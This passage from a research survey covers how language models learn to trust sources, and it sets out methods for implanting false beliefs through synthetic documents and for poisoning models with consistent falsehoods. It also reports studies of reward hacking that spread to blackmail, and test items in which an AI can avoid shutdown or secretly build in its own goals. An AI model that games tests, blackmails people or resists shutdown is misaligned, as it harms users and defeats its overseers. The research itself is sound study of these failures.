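- T5-3B, a model with a different architecture, gave mixed results. When the researchers trained it in two rounds, the effect was clearly present on the data about people but seemed to be absent on the data about creative works.

The effect also appears without pretraining. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99 and each question asked whether that number appeared in a list of eight numbers. The effect was weak but clear over 50 runs. When the researchers added more training questions about each alias, the model's accuracy rose as high as 99% and the definitions stopped making a difference. We would expect this from a good learner, since what a source says matters less when there is plenty of direct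 evidence.

An image model also showed the effect. Its aliases were grids of handwritten digits, and its tags were patterns of black and white squares along the top of the picture. The model needed at least about 50 examples of aliases before it favoured the reliable pattern, and the preference grew with more. This suggests that models can learn which sources to trust without language, but only with enough cases in which the source was right or wrong.

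### Why a tag changes what the model learns

The researchers propose two explanations, which could both be true. The first concerns the small steps by which training changes a model. The gradient of a document's error describes how that error changes as each parameter changes, and in the simplest form of training each step moves the parameters against it. Let $\theta$ be the parameters, $\eta$ the size of the step, $\ell_D$ the error on a definition and $\ell_Q$ the error on a question about the same person. After one step on the definition, the error on the question is approximately

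$$\ell_Q(\theta - \eta\nabla \ell_D) \approx \ell_Q(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla \ell_D \cdot \nabla \ell_Q.$$

Learning a definition helps the model answer the related question if the gradients for the two point in similar directions. The researchers suggest that the first round makes this true for definitions with the reliable tag. Aligning those gradients does little harm, because the definitions and answers agree. With the unreliable tag, a step towards the definition would make the model's answers worse.

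Their measurements support this. After the first round, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, the gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of the matching questions. They were also larger, which increases the effect of each step. But the formula shows that this alignment is nearly the same as the effect itself, described one step at a time, so we still need to know why ordinary training produces the alignment.

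One possible explanation for this alignment comes from earlier theoretical work, which found that training on only a few documents per step tends towards states in which different documents' gradients vary little. This tendency weakens as batches grow. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the preference for the reliable tag also weakened with larger batches, and effectively disappeared when a batch held nearly all the data. But the model also got worse at everything else, so the test isn't decisive. The theory also concerns the distance between gradients, and the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were no closer to those of their questions, and possibly further away. The researchers conclude that alignment is part of the mechanism but that its cause is unclear.

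The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different places and learn to retrieve mainly from the place that held useful ones. New definitions with the reliable tag would then be stored where the model already retrieves from. To test this, the researchers tried to recover the tag from the model's activations while it answered a question about an alias. They succeeded when the tag came between the alias and the name, but not with the usual word order. The preference for the reliable tag appeared with both orders, so it probably doesn't depend on the model identifying, as it answers, which source defined the alias. The model could still have learned to retrieve only from where trusted definitions are stored, and so retrieve noise for everything else. The researchers find this plausible, but they aren't sure why the noise would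 leave no trace in the activations.

The model may simply have learned that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". The researchers find this interpretation insightful but don't think it would have predicted their results, since the first round never rewarded the model for treating later definitions differently. They also trained a model on definitions that used the actual words "is" and "is not". It learned the "is" statements better when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on attributes such as nationality. On the attribute questions, plain words had less effect than random tags with a track record, and later experiments on documents marked as false support the same conclusion.

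### When errors agree with one another

In these experiments, a source is reliable if it agrees with the other documents. When a definition and the answers contradict each other, the model can't determine which is false. Anyone who could write enough answers that match a false source could make it look reliable and make a true source look unreliable.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that teaching a model which sources are reliable could be very useful against misinformation. It might also reduce bias, if developers can produce unbiased text and train the model to treat it as reliable. But they warn that the risks may outweigh these benefits, because conspiracy theories and biases that are common enough to look consistent could poison a model, whether or not anyone intends it. As with corrupted rewards, collecting more text doesn't help if the new text repeats the old errors.

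### Explaining new evidence with old documents

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) offers another way to understand learned trust. Abduction means choosing the explanation that best fits some observations, as when someone sees a wet lawn on a dry day and concludes that the sprinkler was on. It is "out of context" when the possible explanations come from the model's training rather than the prompt. On this view, training on the tagged definitions gives the model the hypothesis that a source is reliable, and the answers that fit the source's definitions are evidence for it.

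To test whether models can reason like this, Imran and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German. Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", always incorrectly. Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these behaviours but contained no examples of them. The researchers then gave each model a conversation containing replies in the style of one chatbot, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

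After seeing one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It had done so 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so the evidence strengthened a guess it already favoured. It failed to identify Albatross and Axolotl, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to use that name. GPT-4o mini showed no convincing sign of the ability. Only one of the six combinations of model and chatbot succeeded, which shows that models can make this kind of inference, but not that they do so dependably.

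None of these trials involved sources of different reliability, so the account of learned trust as abduction is plausible but untested. Imran and colleagues do note that Berglund and colleagues in 2023, and later Krasheninnikov and colleagues, reported that models internalize more from reliable sources.

### Useful text and junk

A corpus from the internet contains far more text than a model can store, so learning which sources are useful could also save space. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store by training them on biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits a model had stored, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times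 stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1.

They then made the useful biographies only one eighth of the training text. The rest was junk text about 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The researchers trained the model for eight times as long, so it still saw each useful fact 100 times, but it stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than it had without the junk. More repetition reduced the loss. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the model stored 3 times less useful knowledge at 300 exposures and 1.3 times less at 1,000.

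When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token (a unit of text reserved for this purpose) at the start of every useful biography, the shortfall at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to twofold, and at 300 exposures it disappeared. They had not told the model that the token marked useful text. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page, and suggest adding domain names to all pretraining documents. However, they tested only the token, and the text that follows a real domain name varies much more in quality.

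"Useful" text here differs from junk in that its facts come up again. All the biographies are invented and none contradicts another, so the junk is no less true. Junk that described the same 1,000 people over and over did no harm. By this measure, a moral view that a single author expresses once would look like junk, while a popular slogan would not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that their own design differs, because in it a useful source is one that agrees with the other data.

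### Web addresses as source labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the suggestion on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. The model had to predict the text but not the name. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

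A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained on the same amount of plain text averaged 55.7%, and one trained on 240 billion tokens of plain text also averaged 56.7%. Adding the labels therefore raised the average as much as training on 50% more text. The researchers found gains for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three collections of web pages. They had the resources to run each experiment only once, though they argue that chance variation should be small.

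One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but the model trained on more plain text reached 37.8, so most of the improvement can be explained without assuming that the labels taught the model to trust accurate sites.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site. The average stayed at 56.7%. They concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents, and that the names don't need to be meaningful. Short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well, at 56.6%. Labels that gave only the end of the domain name, such as "org", did worse, at 56.2%, presumably because they group pages too broadly.

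These results count against the idea that the model relies on the reputation attached to a site's name. They don't rule out learned trust, because the tags in the experiment with famous people were also random strings, and the model still learned to treat them differently. If a scrambled label stays with the same site, a model can learn from the pages how useful that site is. Gao and colleagues accept that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may only organize the corpus better without learning each group's quality. Average test scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experimenter could plant new facts on pages from different sites and check which ones the model retains.

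### Quality scores: two studies with different answers

If models benefit from knowing which documents are good, a quality score should help at least as much as a web address. Two studies from the same Swiss laboratory seem to have conflicting results on this. Both used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Another model had rated a sample of these pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the dataset's creators had used those ratings to score the rest automatically.

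Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that only web addresses sped up training. A model that saw them needed 60 billion tokens to match the results the plain model reached after 100 billion. Quality scores made no clear difference. Later that year, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, reported that a model given quality scores could also match the plain model's final results with 60 billion tokens.

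The earlier study rounded its scores to whole numbers, which left only three levels because the dataset had already dropped pages that scored below 3. The later study used two digits, which gave at least ten times as many levels. It repeated the test with rounded scores and again found no benefit. The table gives the average results on nine tests from *Beyond URLs*.

| Label in front of each document | Average score (%) |
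|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed types | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, freely described | 47.3 |

As with quality scores, finer topic and format labels help and coarser ones don't. Fan and colleagues therefore think detail makes a label useful. This fits the result with scrambled addresses, since detailed labels sort documents into narrower groups. A score of 43 might help because it marks a page as good, or only because it separates the page from those that score 31.

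In *Beyond URLs*, a model that saw both addresses and two-digit scores learned faster at first but finished no better than a model with no labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, adding rounded scores to addresses lowered the average to 46.1. We might expect two labels to do at least as well as one if each helped the model identify which pages deserved more weight. Fan and colleagues suggest in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that the two signals conflict, because the groups the model infers from addresses may not match the groups defined by the scores.

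All these gains are small and depend on how researchers measure them. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 with five worked examples per test question, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 without examples. Fan and colleagues infer that the model needs a longer prompt to recognize what kind of text it is reading. They also couldn't reproduce the gain from including addresses in the first 90% of training and omitting them from the rest. They suggest that differences in data, models or test software may be responsible.

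### Truthful and untruthful authors

Most text has no quality score, and a single web address may host text by thousands of writers. Joshi and colleagues have proposed that language models sort the writers of their training text into types, some truthful and some untruthful. If that is right, a model could judge an unfamiliar writer by their resemblance to others. For example, it would trust a writer who resembled contributors of accurate encyclopedia articles before it had checked any of that writer's claims.

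Models can pick up signs of authorship and quality during pretraining without being told what to look for, which fits part of this idea. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify an article's author from a model's activations, using 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 writers. The classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the model's later layers. In another experiment, they put the same five blank tokens, which carried no information, in front of every document. The model learned to use these tokens differently for documents of high, medium and low quality, and its average score rose to 47.1.

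The hypothesis needs more than this, because a model might group authors by style or subject without grouping them by truthfulness, and recognizing an author as truthful might have little effect on what the model learns from that author. The experiment with two tags shows that a model can learn more from one source than from another, but it used only two sources and marked them clearly. On the open web, a liar can copy the style of an encyclopedia. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that an important next step is to reproduce their result on the kind of data used to train real models. The studies of web addresses use such data, but they don't measure how much the model learns from each source.

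### From facts to conduct

Nearly all these experiments test models on facts, such as someone's occupation or the answer to an exam question. A few results come closer to testing conduct. Gao and colleagues had models write 4,096 passages and scored them for toxicity with an automatic detector. Starting each passage with en.wikipedia.org made the text less toxic, and the reduction was larger for the model trained with web addresses.

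This shows that a source label can control which source a model imitates. But a label can also lower the model's performance. With the address of the forum 4chan in front of each question, the model scored 53.6% on a test of common sense, compared with 60.9% for a trivia site and 54.7% with no address. The model had learned both styles and produced the one that matched the label. A model with good values should behave well without a label, and a different address shouldn't make it behave worse.

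Imran and colleagues tested whether reading about a behaviour makes it easier to train. They took two copies of GPT-4o, only one of which had read the descriptions of the three chatbots, and trained both to behave like Axolotl. The training had seven rounds, using replies with more and more words that began with vowels. The copy that had read the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while the other needed all seven. If the same were true of ethical behaviour, reading a handbook of medical ethics could make later training in considerate behaviour more effective, even if the reading changed little by itself.

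It is uncertain why learning was faster. The trained model called itself Axolotl more often at first, but did so less after the second round, apart from a brief rise in the fifth, even as its behaviour became more like Axolotl's. Starting words with vowels also doesn't conflict with a model's other aims, whereas good conduct often does.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that models could adopt principles of reasoning from texts that describe them. Their example is functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice that encourages agents to cooperate with others who reason as they do. A model trained only to predict the next word would normally have no incentive to make its later predictions easier. If it adopted this theory, it might sacrifice accuracy now to make future text easier to predict, in effect cooperating with later copies of itself. The researchers did not test this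 speculation, but it illustrates how what a model internalizes could change its aims as well as its beliefs. Developers might not want every principle from a trusted source to change a model's aims.

Their experiment with two tags could be adapted to test conduct directly. The first round would contain rules for an assistant in a clinic instead of definitions, along with examples in which the assistant follows the rules with one tag and breaks the rules with the other. The second round would add new rules without examples, such as "ask the patient before sharing test results with relatives". The researchers would then put the model in charge of messages at a simulated clinic, where asking first would delay an urgent task. If the model followed new rules with the reliable tag more often than those with the other tag, learned trust would extend to conduct, at least for rules of that kind.

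## Experiments in which warnings and source labels fail

Models usually believed documents marked with warnings when researchers tried versions of this method on several large models, where "believed" means that they answered and acted as though the claims were true. Marking documents would be simpler than the method in the experiment with two tags, where the model learned which source to favour from how often each had been right. Developers would mark every post from the abusive forum as false or harmful and train on the posts with everything else, expecting the model to discount them.

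### How researchers implant a belief

Most of these tests use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has four steps.

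1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. Have another model list kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, think of ideas for each kind, write the documents and revise them.
3. Put a short marker in front of each document, which the model reads but doesn't learn to predict, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
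4. Train the model to predict the text, as in pretraining.

The researchers used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 per claim to generate. They sorted the claims into four classes by how much the model's existing knowledge conflicts with them:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
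- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

A model might repeat a claim without relying on it, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. To measure generality, they tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To measure robustness, they tested whether the belief survived challenges, such as telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from common sense, or having another model argue with it over several turns. To examine internal representations, they trained simple classifiers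 to separate true from false statements using the model's activations, and checked how these classified the implanted claim.

Most implanted beliefs did well on all three measures, but the blatantly false ones were fragile. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A stricter classifier, trained to find implanted falsehoods, detected most and missed only the most plausible. Putting a claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it produced a shallower belief, which the model used in its work but often gave up under pressure.

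### Credible names and disclaimers

Slocum and colleagues cited the experiment with two tags as their reason for also testing whether a model learns more from sources that look trustworthy. They had a language model rewrite the documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. These three versions implanted the beliefs equally well. A fourth version, which replaced technical terms with everyday language, lowered belief on some tests, but its documents were also more generic. Whether the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with the description of the invented world mattered more than how trustworthy their sources looked.

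Models see a famous university's track record during pretraining, so its name should have made a difference if they had learned to trust such institutions strongly. But the test only compared a real laboratory with an invented one. None of the versions attributed the claims to a disreputable source, so the test doesn't show whether models would trust a medical handbook more than an abusive forum.

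The researchers then put disclaimers at the top of every document. One stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong. A third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All three weakened belief only in the egregious claims. When shown these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the model easily found the disclaimers and recognized that the documents were false. Either the model didn't use this ability during training, or it did and absorbed the claims anyway.

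### Documents that repeatedly deny their own claims

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, made the warnings much harder to miss. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They began and ended each document with several sentences warning that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and asked each copy 50 questions, some designed to detect whether it was merely repeating what it had read.

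| Training documents | Average belief in the claim (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4 |
| Same documents with warnings | 88.6 |
| Warnings that also give the correct facts | 39.9 |

The warnings removed only about 4% of the documents' effect. Models still believed the claims even when a reminder that they were false came before and after every sentence that mentioned them. The model could understand the warnings, since its belief rate was only 15.3% when it read the same documents in a prompt without training on them.

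Other versions presented the claim as fiction, attributed it to an unreliable source, or gave it a 3% chance of being true. When the researchers tested these on the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model's belief in the claim rose from 12.0% to more than 97% in every case. The test of credible names did not include a source labelled unreliable, but this one did, and the label gave no useful protection. The researchers found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also neglected warnings.

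Corrections worked better when they were specific. Telling the model that Noah Lyles, not Sheeran, had won the race removed more than half of the effect, though less for the more plausible claims. Putting the negation inside the claim worked best. After training on new documents with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

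The 7% came from documents stating that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, is not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was one when asked openly, but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry. The model had apparently linked the name with the profession because they kept appearing together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the same explanation for why their model learned something even from a source that was always wrong.

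A source label comments on text from outside without changing it, and this is the form of warning that fails. For example, a label on a forum thread leaves the sentence "doctors should lie to patients" intact. Rewriting the sentence as "doctors should not lie to patients" would probably work, but someone would have to find and edit every bad sentence, and labels are attractive because they avoid that work.

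### Warnings against a kind of behaviour

The test most relevant to values used conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly. Mayne and colleagues began each conversation with a warning telling the model not to produce responses like these. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the conversations as documents, much as they might appear on a web page, and asked it three sets of questions. The first set resembled the conversations, the second came from earlier research on misbehaving models, and the third asked for everyday advice where a bad answer could be dangerous.

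The model misbehaved about as often as one trained on conversations without the warnings. The effect was strongest on questions close to the training examples, and it didn't appear in every model. Still, it suggests that if a chapter of a medical handbook quoted the forum's cruelest replies to show trainee doctors what to avoid, a model trained on that chapter might learn to write such replies, even if every example carried a warning.

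### Why training ignores the warning

Let $d$ be a warning and $c$ the false story that follows it. When training reaches the story, it lowers

$$-\log P(c \mid d),$$

the model's error in predicting the story after reading the warning. A user who later asks about the Olympics doesn't include the warning. The model could have learned to tell the story only after a warning, or to treat it as true everywhere. Both would predict the training documents well, so the documents alone don't determine which the model learns.

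Mayne and colleagues tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained a model on documents with repeated warnings, together with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model's error on new, similar documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as when it was trained without the questions, so it could predict the documents and still deny the claim. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the claim rose quickly. Something in the model or the training process favours treating the claim as true, but the researchers don't know what.

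### Objections and replies

Critics asked why models don't think Harry Potter is real, since pretraining includes so much text about him. Mayne and colleagues replied that many other documents describe him as a character in books and films. In a test left out of the paper, they trained on equal numbers of documents asserting a claim and documents denying it within the sentence. Belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero. Even if labels have little effect, then, models may avoid many false beliefs because other documents in ordinary web text contradict them.

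Retracted scientific papers are a natural test because the warning is often only a notice at the top. In rough early experiments, the researchers found cases where a model stated a retracted paper's findings as fact but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. They don't consider this firm evidence because the training data may include copies from before the retraction.

Another objection was that the researchers had adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which might change its answers without changing its deeper knowledge. They replied that varying the number of added parameters made little difference, but they haven't tried training the whole model. They also agreed that smaller training steps and a more varied mixture of documents would be worth testing.

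### Prompts that prevent or control belief

Slocum and colleagues found one reliable way to stop a model from absorbing false claims. They trained it on conversations instead of documents. At the top of each conversation, they listed the claims, labeled them false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed these instructions, the model did not believe the claims. They think training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. Similar instructions at the top of documents reduced belief but didn't prevent it for every kind of claim.

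The instruction to pretend may have worked mainly because it also contained the false facts, so the model could take them from the prompt without storing them. In a short experiment outside their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, even though the replies still contained entire documents asserting it. The same mechanism would also explain why a warning alone fails, since knowing that a story is false doesn't help the model predict what the story says.

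In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, the longer disclaimer also summarized the false story, and it failed for most claims. But the disclaimer was part of the document, so if the model was also learning to predict it, the model still had to learn the story.

Newer work deliberately ties a model's beliefs to its prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag, so that researchers could test its behaviour under many false beliefs without training a new model for each. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen, and counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt.

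On simple questions, belief in new facts rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On some harder tests, the model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact. But it gave up its beliefs more easily when users pushed back.

A label can control what a model believes, but only under the right training conditions. Sutradhar and Roger compared three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At the lowest, the model believed the false facts only when they appeared in the tag. At twice and four times that rate, it believed them without the tag too. This gives some support to the suggestion that Mayne and colleagues should try smaller steps, but a tag that states a fact differs from a warning that denies one, so smaller steps may not make the warning work.

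### Why a random tag worked when warnings failed

The success of the random tags seems to conflict with the failure of plain warnings, and there are several possible explanations.

A label may need a track record before it affects learning. The random tags had one, but the warnings did not, because the training data contained no examples of similar warnings proving correct. In reply to critics, Mayne and colleagues suggested that models may have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn how to use them. They proposed pretraining on many such documents, together with others that plainly describe the same claims as false. A small-scale test of this proposal gave mixed or negative results.

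Other evidence on track records is mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the words "is" and "is not" as tags without a record, and these made a difference on only one kind of question. Sutradhar and Roger found that their tag worked better after the model had seen it with more facts, but that repeating the same facts helped less. With 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 500 raised belief only from 21% to 32%. The strongest evidence against the track-record explanation is that well-known institutions, which do have a record, were no more persuasive than invented ones.

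Repetition might also overwhelm a label. In the second round of the tag experiment, a single definition introduced each alias, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim. They found that 10,000 were enough to implant the more plausible claims firmly. If a disclaimer reduced each document's influence by three quarters, the 40,000 would still have the effect of 10,000, and belief in those claims would hardly fall. This fits the finding that disclaimers weakened only egregious claims, since more documents do increase belief in those. It doesn't fully explain why credible names made no difference even on measures where more documents still increased belief.

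The two findings may also differ less than they seem to, because the effect of the tags was small. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could detect it because they compared about 320 people per tag in each of 20 runs. Slocum and colleagues used 24 claims, which varied widely in how easily the model absorbed them. They reported no strong effect of credibility, but there could still have been a weak one. Mayne and colleagues similarly conclude that if models have a mechanism for telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, it either doesn't extend to warnings like theirs or is weaker than expected.

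The small size of the effect and the heavy repetition probably explain much of the conflict. It is still unknown whether a track record could make a plain warning effective. This question matters most for differential trust, because developers could build such a record on purpose.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would invent several thousand claims about unknown people, so that the model had no earlier knowledge that could conflict with them. In the first round, one copy of the model would train on documents that carry a warning if other documents contradict them and no warning if other documents confirm them. Another copy would train with the same warning placed at random. In the second round, both copies would train on new claims, some with the warning and some without. Each claim would appear in 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents.

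If labels work only after a model has been trained on examples of their correct use, the warning would lower belief only in the copy that had such training. If repetition overwhelms labels, the warning would work for claims that appear once or ten times but not for those that appear thousands of times. If the effect is small, it would be detectable at every level of repetition, but only by averaging over many claims and runs. Training further copies with a random string in place of the warning would show whether the warning's wording has any effect beyond that of its record of correct use.

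### Beliefs that don't govern decisions

A model's measured belief may not predict how the model uses it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In a guessing game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, such as whether it was one of four given cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick the capital from eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same training with true statements.

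The rule can correct one wrong answer in seven, which hides some errors, but the gap is already there before the rule is applied. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time. The repetitive training may also matter, since Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents make a belief spread further into related tasks.

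A model can also make wrong decisions when its direct answers look right. In a run with 500 statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for some countries, yet those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that changed from the true capital to the false one. Later training on true statements restored the models' answers but not their decisions. A warning that improves what a model says about a claim may therefore not remove all of the claim's influence.

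For values, the gap can be larger. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as blackmailing people. Earlier researchers had found that stating in the training prompt that the hacking is acceptable can prevent the unrelated misbehavior. To test whether documents could provide the same protection in advance, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws.

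The model passed the researchers' tests of belief depth. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own exploits. The researchers then rewarded it for solving coding problems that had faulty tests, and it learned to cheat. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for models that hadn't read the documents. Putting the sentence in the prompt during this training kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

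Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad conduct, even though they changed what it said about cheating. In another test, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did express those views after learning to cheat. Documents could add a new association more predictably than replace an old one. A model might therefore learn to defend the medical handbook in debate and still draw the wrong lesson when a clinic's booking system rewards it for ticking the consent box itself.

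## Experiments that change a model's values by weighting its documents

A model can learn a document's content without being affected by the warning attached to it. Changing how much of each source goes into the training data avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on labels. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether such changes affect a model's choices as well as its factual knowledge.

### How developers set the weights

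Developers grade a whole web corpus by training a small model, called a quality classifier, to distinguish approved examples, such as textbook chapters, from a random sample of ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every page in the corpus, and the developers keep the pages that score above a chosen cut-off.

If the two groups are the same size, a well-trained classifier gives page $x$ the following odds of belonging with the approved examples:

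$$\frac{P(\text{approved} \mid x)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid x)} = \frac{p_A(x)}{p_W(x)}.$$

Here $p_A(x)$ is how common such a page is among the approved examples, and $p_W(x)$ is how common it is on the web. The score therefore measures any resemblance to the approved examples that the classifier can detect. A polished essay in favour of deceiving patients may score higher than a kind but badly spelled forum reply. To select for values, developers would need approved and ordinary examples that differ in little besides their values.

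Developers can also repeat a favoured source. If a source contributes $n$ tokens to a corpus of $N$, training on it $k$ times gives it a share of

$$\frac{kn}{N+(k-1)n}.$$

Suppose writing on medical ethics makes up 1 billion of a corpus's 500 billion tokens, or 0.2%. Including five copies of that writing raises its share to about 1% (5/504). If a cut-off also removes half of everything else, the share rises to about 2%. Repetition alone would need about 55 copies to reach 10%. Developers can also choose the mixture they want first and draw documents to match it. In a run of 500 billion tokens, a 2% share for medical ethics means training on those texts ten times.

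### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

The web contains a great deal of science fiction and safety research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model told that it is an AI assistant might behave like the AI systems it has read about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. The researchers compared four versions:

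- One model trained on the ordinary text.
- For another, a list of blocked terms removed most writing about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text. The researchers filled the gap by drawing again from the rest, so the average remaining document counted about 1.1 times.
- A third model trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
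- The last trained on the ordinary text plus the same share of documents about AI systems behaving well.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, which included news articles, research papers and plot summaries. In each document, an AI makes a high-stakes choice, and the text explains why the AI rejects the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers want. The misaligned action always had some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, the model must design its successor and can either build in the developers' goals or secretly build in its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

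The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, before and after it was fine-tuned as a chat assistant. The figures after fine-tuning come from prompts telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Before, matched questions | Before, unmatched questions | After, matched questions | After, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
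| Ordinary text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Most writing about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing writing about AI did, and most of the advantage remained after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the added documents show an AI considering a misaligned action and deciding against it. The model trained without writing about AI had seen few such decisions. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about safety methods in general, calling filtering "subtractive" because it steers a system away from harm without giving it anything good to aim for.

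However, the comparison gives the added documents an advantage, because the researchers generated about 2,800 good documents for each matched question, while the blocklist removed both good and bad writing about AI. The unmatched questions are a fairer test, but they have the same two-choice format and deal with similar dangers. Removing text and adding good documents together worked slightly better than adding good documents alone, so removing text may still help a little. With both, the rate on matched questions was 4.2% before fine-tuning and 7.3% after it.

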